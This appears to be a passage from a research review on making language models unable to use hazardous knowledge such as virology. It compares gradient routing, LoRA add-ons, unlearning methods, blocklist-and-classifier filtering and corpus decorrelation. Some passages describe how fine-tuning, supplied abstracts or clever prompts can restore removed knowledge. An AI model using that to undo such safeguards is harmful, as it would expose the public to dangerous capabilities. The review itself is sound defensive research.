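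With the probability set to 0.3, GRAM performed almost as well as filtering. Its compute ratio was 0.95 on topics with the module on and 0.77 with it off, compared with 0.96 and 0.78 for filtered models. The ratios for removed topics are high because models can learn most of the language these topics require from children's stories on other topics. Fine-tuning on a removed topic raised the ratio to 0.86 with GRAM and 0.87 with filtering.

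### Virology, cybersecurity and larger models

For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four specialist subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They included general scientific papers so that the models couldn't treat academic formatting as a sign of a specialist subject.

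One GRAM model closely matched five separately trained models, four of which each covered a different specialist subject while the fifth covered none. MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes an ordinary model's predictions on the forget text as uncertain as possible, was much easier to reverse by fine-tuning.

A simpler approach did as well as GRAM in this test. The researchers trained a model on the general data alone, froze it, and then trained a small add-on for each subject using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which changes a layer's weights by adding the product of two small matrices. The original model is never trained on the specialist text, and deleting the add-ons restores it exactly. GRAM's main advantage was that its modules could be combined, so a developer with four modules can choose among sixteen combinations. Virology performance was the same with all four modules on as with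 the virology module alone, but switching on all the LoRA add-ons made performance worse in every category.

These results are less informative about closely related subjects. The general score is an average over web text, code and papers, so it could hide a loss in cell biology. Shilov and colleagues' separate scores for related subjects would be more likely to reveal such a loss. The web text almost certainly also contains some virology, which both GRAM and the filtered models trained on as general text. The experiment therefore tests the removal of what specialist papers add to that virology.

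The researchers then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with more data for the larger ones. With GRAM, LoRA and filtering alike, larger models fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subjects. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can get from any text, while large models learn more that is specific to a subject. In absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects, as Roland and colleagues note in a summary for Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog.

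The two largest model sizes had only one run each. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's score on retained virology was unexpectedly high, which the researchers attribute to an interaction between the model's size and GRAM's settings. They marked their guess at the correct value on the graph.

Larger models also recovered less of a removed subject through fine-tuning, but the test became easier to pass as the models grew. The researchers always fine-tuned on about half a million tokens per removed subject, which is about 22% of the original text on that subject for the smallest model but 0.2% for the largest. Shilov and colleagues used a harder test, fine-tuning their much smaller model until it had recovered.

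### Missing labels

In another experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 400 million parameters after removing the labels from a random half of the training data. For filtering and LoRA, they treated the unlabelled text as general text. For GRAM, they switched on every module for this text and let the whole network learn from it.

| Half of the data unlabelled | General text | Removed subjects |
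|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| LoRA | not reported in the text | 0.85 |

GRAM removed much more but slightly reduced general performance. To get this result, the researchers had to shrink each module from 10% of the normal block's width to 1.25% and make the core slightly smaller. They attribute the result to absorption but did not test that explanation directly.

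Random labelling errors are probably easier to handle than real ones. A classifier is most likely to miss the virology documents that look least like the others, and a virology module may also be least likely to absorb those documents. Roland and colleagues list non-random labelling errors as an open question. The Wikipedia experiment is some evidence that SGTM can handle them, because its labels came from a real classifier and covered whole articles.

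Clustered gradient routing is a variant that needs no topic labels. Without labels, a developer has to check after training whether any part of the network corresponds to virology, as with decorrelated data. The parts may not match the subjects into which people divide knowledge. Roland and colleagues cite Golechha and colleagues (2025), who trained networks to form clusters of neurons, with little interaction between clusters, and found that the clusters did not become more specialised by task.

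Roland and colleagues also warn that GRAM, like any other method, may be unable to separate capabilities that overlap heavily. They measured only how well the models predict text, and they don't know whether instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, would preserve the separation. Anthropic had not used GRAM in its production models when the paper came out in July 2026.

### Separation without ablation

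Cloud, Shilov and Roland and their colleagues all deleted the parameters they had set aside. Wybitul and colleagues kept theirs and tested unlearning methods that were not given the locations of those parameters. They made the six Wikipedia models described in the first section by using SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training.

To check that the models differed, the researchers averaged the final layer's activity over each test article and measured how far the biology articles lay from the others. By all three measures they used, the distance grew with more masking, and it grew most between 40% and 60%. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment also moved away from the remaining subjects, about a quarter to a third as far as biology did, even though the masking did not distinguish between these two groups. The researchers suspect absorption, since such articles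 contain some biology.

These measures compare groups of documents, so they don't show whether individual neurons became modular, or whether biology and medicine had different directions within an article that covers both.

The researchers then applied RMU and two other methods to each model. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) focuses gradient ascent on the words that the model predicts confidently, while training on the retain set. Weight divergence regularization (WDR) trains on the retain set while pushing the parameters away from their original values. The table compares the most separated models with the ordinary model when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

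| Method | Damage to unrelated subjects | Damage to medicine, chemistry, environment |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times less | About 4 times less |
| RMU | About 4 times less | No clear difference |
| WDR | 1.3 times less, errors overlap | Slightly less, errors overlap |

The result for WGA is the most convincing because the six models fell into the same two groups on unlearning as on separation, and the benefit extended to the related subjects, which the unlearning method did nothing to protect. RMU's fourfold improvement matters less in practice because RMU did little damage to begin with, about a hundredth as much as WDR. The model with 20% masking also did about as well with RMU as the most separated models, although its representations were much less separated.

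The six models started with different knowledge of biology, and Wybitul and colleagues measured the rise in loss from each model's own starting point, which makes "equal forgetting" harder to interpret. The model with masking throughout used the same kind of SGTM set-up as Shilov and colleagues, whose intact model had an 85% compute penalty on biology. A rise of 0.4 may mean something different for a model that has learned little biology, and weakly learned knowledge may be easier to remove, as Krishnan and colleagues found with rarely repeated facts. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training method may have changed more than entanglement.

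Even so, all six models used the same data and unlearning methods, so neither can explain the differences. This supports the claim that removing knowledge does less damage to a network's other knowledge when the two are represented separately, though here the separation came from gradient masks rather than changes to the data.

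## What decorrelating a pretraining corpus would require

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced, can separate knowledge without changing the training text. To get the same separation from data alone, a developer would have to choose which variables to decorrelate, label the corpus for each of them, and add text with the combinations of variables it lacks. Much of this work overlaps with data filtering, which leaves unwanted text out, so research on filtering gives evidence about how much effort decorrelation would take and whether it is worthwhile.

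### How many combinations

A set of d yes-or-no variables has 2^d combinations, each a corner, so ten variables have 1,024. If each variable records whether a document covers a particular subject, 638 of those combinations include five or more subjects, and few natural documents cover that many.

In the linear theory of Dorrell and colleagues, filling every corner is enough to make the code modular but isn't always necessary. With five variables, sixteen of the 32 combinations were enough because any four variables were still independent. Independence among any four is also enough for larger numbers of variables. Suppose each variable is 1 or −1 equally often, and let X be a weighted sum of at least two of them, with variance σ² and lowest value −m. Theorem 2.1 then requires m to be greater than σ. The product (X + m)(X − σ)² is never negative, and if any three variables are independent,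 its average is 2σ²(m − σ). So m is at least σ, and independence among any four variables rules out m = σ.

Statisticians call sets of combinations with this property resolution V designs, and use them for experiments with many factors. Ten variables need only 128 combinations, and twenty need 512 instead of more than a million. However, the developer would have to make these combinations equally common, while full coverage only requires each combination to occur. Checking only pairs of variables would be easier still, but it can miss the gap that matters, as the three-variable example showed.

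Even independent data with no gaps may not be enough unless there is a lot of it. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained networks to compute several unrelated functions at once, each with its own output and its own independently varying input. They called a network modular if each input's signal passed through its own group of neurons. Weight decay alone did not make the networks modular, but penalizing the product of each neuron's squared activity and its squared outgoing weights did, as did adding random noise that grew with the neuron's activity.

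With this penalty, the number of training examples needed for modularity grew exponentially with the number of inputs. The researchers argue that this is because a network can only discover that an output doesn't depend on some input by comparing examples that are close together. If comparisons work only within 1/m of each input's range, D inputs divide the input space into m^D boxes. Each box needs at least D examples, so the total is about D × m^D. For m = 3, this is 324 examples with four inputs and 590,490 with ten.

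A network built with the right connections from the start would need only about as many examples as it takes to learn one function. This supports using methods like gradient routing, which fix part of the structure before training. But the calculation assumes a learner that could fit any function of continuous inputs, so the exponential growth in the number of examples may not apply to subjects in text.

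### A worked example with virology

Suppose a corpus of 16 billion tokens contains 40 million tokens of virology, roughly the sizes in Roland and colleagues' main experiment. Suppose also, for illustration, that 90% of the virology and 10% of the other text is technical prose. A developer wants to be able to remove the model's knowledge of virology without harming its ability to read technical prose.

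| Millions of tokens | Technical | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| **Virology** | 36 | 4 |
| **Other subjects** | 1,596 | 14,364 |

Subject and style become independent if technical prose makes up 10% of the virology too. The developer could achieve this in several ways:

| Method | Work or loss | Virology in the new corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Add plain-language virology | 320 million new tokens | 360 million |
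| Repeat the existing plain virology | Each text used 81 times | 360 million |
| Delete technical virology | 35.6 million tokens lost | 4.4 million |
| Rewrite technical virology in plain language | 32 million tokens rewritten | 40 million |

Adding or repeating text would multiply the amount of virology by nine. The model would then learn more about the subject the developer may want to remove, and Krishnan and colleagues found that frequently repeated facts were harder to unlearn. Deletion would leave less than half a million tokens of technical virology, so little that the developer might as well filter out the rest. Rewriting would keep the subject using the fewest resources, but it would remove most of the technical detail from the corpus unless the plain-language versions could express it.

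Adding counterfactual copies would also require a lot of new text. If the developer added a copy of every virology document in the opposite style, half of the virology would be technical. Half of the remaining text would then have to be technical too, so the other 15.96 billion tokens would also need copies in the opposite style.

Range independence requires much less, because all four cells already contain text. If the linear theory with perfect reconstruction applied, the developer would not have to add any text. But plain-language virology makes up only one token in 4,000, and when Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, even a corner with one example in a hundred could count as empty. The amount of new text needed is therefore between nothing and 320 million tokens, and no existing theory narrows this down for a language model. The correlation coefficient doesn't help much, because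 it is only 0.13 here even though the virology text is heavily skewed towards technical prose. It is this low because virology is so rare.

### Writing the missing text

Computation is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter of the model that writes it, while training on a token takes about six per parameter of the model being trained. If new text makes up a share f of the original corpus, writing it costs

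(f / 3) × (size of the writing model / size of the trained model)

as a fraction of the cost of training on that corpus. In the virology example f is 2%, so a writing model ten times as large as the trained one would add about 7%. Reading source documents and checking the results would add more.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) faced the problem in the example in practice in *Deep Ignorance*, when they wanted to filter hazardous biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their labelled examples were almost all scientific papers, so a classifier trained on them might have missed the same content in a lecture or a news article. So they had a language model rewrite each hazardous paper as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article, and did the same for some general biology papers. This produced about 90,000 new documents. They reported that generating synthetic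 data took 1.33 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.4% of the computation used to train one model.

Decorrelating their 550-billion-token corpus would be a much bigger job. At the virology example's proportions, it would need 11 billion tokens of new plain-language virology. Qian, Ross and colleagues had already run a rewriter over a whole corpus, but it made only small changes to references to people.

Quality is harder to guarantee. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding deliberately false biology to the last stage of training, hoping it would make a filtered model's ignorance harder to undo. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two versions of the hazardous papers, one with errors too subtle for a non-expert to notice and one full of references to school-level cell biology. Neither clearly improved on filtering alone, and the false text often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology. The researchers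 suspect it made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better on multiple-choice questions.

A rewrite without deliberate errors could still teach a model something unintended. Rewriting can also easily create a new correlation, such as the one between hazardous biology and basic cell biology in the version full of school biology.

### Labels accurate enough to balance

O'Brien and colleagues filtered documents in two stages. They first flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist of 6,178. They then classified the flagged documents with ModernBERT, a small language model they had fine-tuned for the task.

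On a test set of papers and web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents (its recall), but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous (its precision). Shilov and colleagues attribute these figures to a classifier, but the figures are for the blocklist alone.

The blocklist's precision is probably much lower on ordinary web text, where hazardous documents are far rarer than in the test set. More than a third of the test documents were hazardous. In the main pretraining data, the blocklist flagged 8.4% of documents. The classifier then removed only 0.94% of all documents, using a threshold of 50%. If the classifier was roughly accurate, only about one in nine flagged documents was hazardous.

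Labels that wrongly include many harmless documents can still be used for filtering, because losing some of those documents does little damage, but they are not accurate enough for balancing. If eight of every nine documents labelled "virology" are really about other biology, a developer who balances that label is mostly balancing biology in general. The real correlation between virology and technical prose could remain almost unchanged.

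The developer also needs to know how many documents each cell contains, which depends on the classifier's threshold. O'Brien and colleagues usually set it at about 1% to catch as much as possible. In the data for the last stage of training, this removed about 5% of documents, compared with 2% at a threshold of 50%. Changing the threshold would change all the quantities in the virology example. The developer would also have to label the benign variables, which a filter can ignore.

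Creating and applying the two-stage filter took 0.83% as many operations as training a model, but the filtering run used a larger fraction of hardware time. It occupied 80 GPUs for about a day and a half, or about 2,900 GPU-hours, which is roughly 18% of the 15,600 or so that training took. The researchers also started with papers that experts had already sorted for WMDP, a project whose datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. Someone would have to produce a similar collection for a new subject.

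### Why not leave the text out?

A developer who can label text well enough to rewrite it could delete it instead. O'Brien and colleagues' results make this a serious objection to rewriting. They tested models' knowledge of hazardous biology with and without showing the answer options, and guessing scores 25% on both tests. The last column gives the average score on four general tests.

| Filter | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | General tests |
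|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Filtering reduced scores on the harder test to chance level, with little or no damage to general performance. The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards withstood.

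Removing whole documents still removes the benign subjects they cover, a side effect that decorrelation is meant to avoid. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, reduced this side effect by filtering individual tokens. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder also replaced those tokens in the input.

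The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. When medical tokens were hidden during training, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were filtered out instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse in biology, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

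The labels came from a classifier with 224 million parameters and an F1 score of 0.89 on web text. The researchers trained it on tokens they had marked as medical or not, using the internal features of another language model. Labelling whole sentences or documents instead of individual tokens made the filter only slightly worse. Random labelling errors did much more harm. Lowering the threshold could compensate for them in larger models, but those models then lost some of the knowledge they were meant to keep.

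This sets a high standard for decorrelation. Token filtering needs labels for only one variable and no new text, and it leaves most of a mixed document in place. It might also be an easy way to supply a combination of subjects that the corpus lacks. A developer could keep the original documents and add copies in which a placeholder replaces the virology, which would give the model examples of cell biology without virology. Nobody has tested whether this separates the two subjects, and the placeholder would itself become a cue correlated with virology.

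Decorrelation, like filtering, requires developers to label the target before training. This weakens one argument for making knowledge removable later, which is that developers can't filter for a danger they don't foresee. To prepare for an unknown target, they would have to decorrelate a long list of candidates, and each new candidate would double the number of combinations. Putting each fact in its own sentence, as Wu and colleagues did, is one of the few changes that don't require such a list.

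Trusted users are another reason to keep the knowledge. A vaccine laboratory might need virology that the public version of a model lacks. Rathi and Radford suggest training the filtered text back into a restricted version. They expect this to take fairly little compute for the developer but still a lot for an attacker, because most of the effect of filtering appears early in training. Roland and colleagues' LoRA add-ons worked similarly. GRAM did better than both add-ons and filtering when half of the labels were missing, but it separates the knowledge with masks, so its result isn't a reason to change the data.

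Keeping the knowledge may also allow finer control. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions. The one that had never seen medical tokens refused about twice as often as the ordinary model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. But the filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who wanted a model to explain how vaccines work but refuse to help make a virus more dangerous would need it to tell the two requests apart.

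The case for decorrelation is stronger when the variable appears throughout most of the corpus. Filtering out gender or tone would delete much of the text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but less well for tendencies such as toxicity. They point to earlier models that became easier to attack in some ways after developers filtered out toxic text. Balancing or swapping can weaken the links between such a variable and others, although the experiments on gender gave mixed results.

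### When no honest text fills the gap

Accurate text can't always cover one subject without another. For example, no one can explain how a virus enters a cell without using some cell biology. Whether this prevents clean removal depends on which subject requires the other.

If virology requires cell biology, the corpus will lack documents that involve virology without cell biology. The linear theory predicts a mixed code, but it might be tolerable, with one neuron for virology and another for cell biology without virology. Deleting the first neuron would leave cell biology intact in documents that don't mention viruses. The problem is worse when the benign subject depends on the targeted one. A developer who wants to remove biology and keep medicine would need medical texts that don't assume any biology, and few useful ones exist.

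Even if the corpus is decorrelated, a model may be able to infer a removed fact from facts it still knows. Suppose facts A and B together imply C, and the developer wants to remove only C. Many texts may mention A and B without C, so every combination can occur in the corpus. But a model that knows A and B may still work out C. To prevent that, the developer would have to remove A or B too, weaken the model's reasoning in general, or train it not to draw this one conclusion. The first option removes useful knowledge, and the second damages the whole model. The third is likely to be shallow, so a clever prompt or a little fine-tuning would bring C back.

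Critics of unlearning extend this argument from facts to abilities. Writing secure software requires understanding how attackers break into it. A doctor who can choose the right drug also knows which ones would do harm. If the dangerous and useful abilities are the same ability, no change to the data can give them separate representations. On this view, unlearning works for isolated facts, such as somebody's private data, but not for most dangerous capabilities.

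The argument is convincing for abilities such as finding security flaws, where the attacker and the defender do much the same work. It is weaker for knowledge that comes from experiments. Nobody can deduce the outcome of a particular laboratory study from general biology, so removing knowledge of that outcome need not require removing the biology. The medical experiment also shows that closely related subjects can be separated to a good degree. Token filtering reduced medical exam scores almost to the level of guessing, with only a small loss in biology.

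However, these models were too small to be good tests of what a strong reasoner could reconstruct. The medical ones had at most 1.8 billion parameters, and those of O'Brien and colleagues had 6.9 billion. Rathi and Radford warn that larger models might learn dangerous capabilities from a few missed samples or from examples in a prompt. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models answered questions about hazardous biology well when given the abstract of a relevant paper, which a search could supply. The models had kept their general ability to read and apply scientific text, as the developers intended.

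Removing knowledge also doesn't determine what the model will output in its place. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models answered a medical question by describing bone cysts as a type of bacteria. A developer might therefore need to add refusal training after an ablation, and the model would still have to recognise which questions to refuse.

### Why correlations are useful to a model

Even if a developer could fill every cell, the new corpus would lack useful correlations. Correlations help a model predict ordinary text, as the earlier calculation of lost bits showed, and they can also save space inside the network.

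Prieto and colleagues studied this in the autoencoders they trained on Wikipedia words. Those networks had to represent 10,000 words in far fewer dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition. The network reconstructs word i as

x̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ)

Here xᵢ is 1 if word i occurs in the text and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is the word's direction and bᵢ is a bias. The sum is interference from other words whose directions overlap with wᵢ. If words occur independently, this interference is noise, which the network suppresses with a negative bias and the ReLU. If they tend to occur together, the interference is evidence that word i is present.

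Using this evidence can make the weights much smaller. Keeping 10,000 words distinct by suppressing interference requires a squared length of about 1 for each word's direction, or about 10,000 in total. If correlations were so strong that 200 dimensions captured all the variation, the total would be only 200. Real text lies between these extremes, but weight decay pushes a network to use whatever correlation there is.

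For example, the network could hardly reconstruct the word "Beatles" when no other word was present. In 81% of the test samples that contained it, other words improved the reconstruction. When similar contexts appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias stopped the network from adding the word by mistake.

If a developer rewrote the corpus so that "Beatles" no longer occurred with the band members' names, this help would disappear, and the network would have to give the word a more distinct direction or represent it less accurately. This is an inference from how the autoencoder works, and the effect could be smaller in a language model. The developer would break only the links between chosen subjects, so the network could still use the correlation between "virus" and "capsid". Wider networks also have less need to make words share directions. When Prieto and colleagues increased the number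 of dimensions, the directions for the months of the year became almost orthogonal, although the months were still correlated in the text.

Prieto and colleagues also note that interference helps less when new data has different correlations from the training data. Decorrelating a corpus would mean creating this mismatch deliberately.

But the same sharing makes deletion harmful. If a network reconstructs "Beatles" mainly from the names of the band's members, deleting those names would also remove most of its ability to represent "Beatles". Giving the word its own direction would protect it, but would leave the network less capacity for other things.
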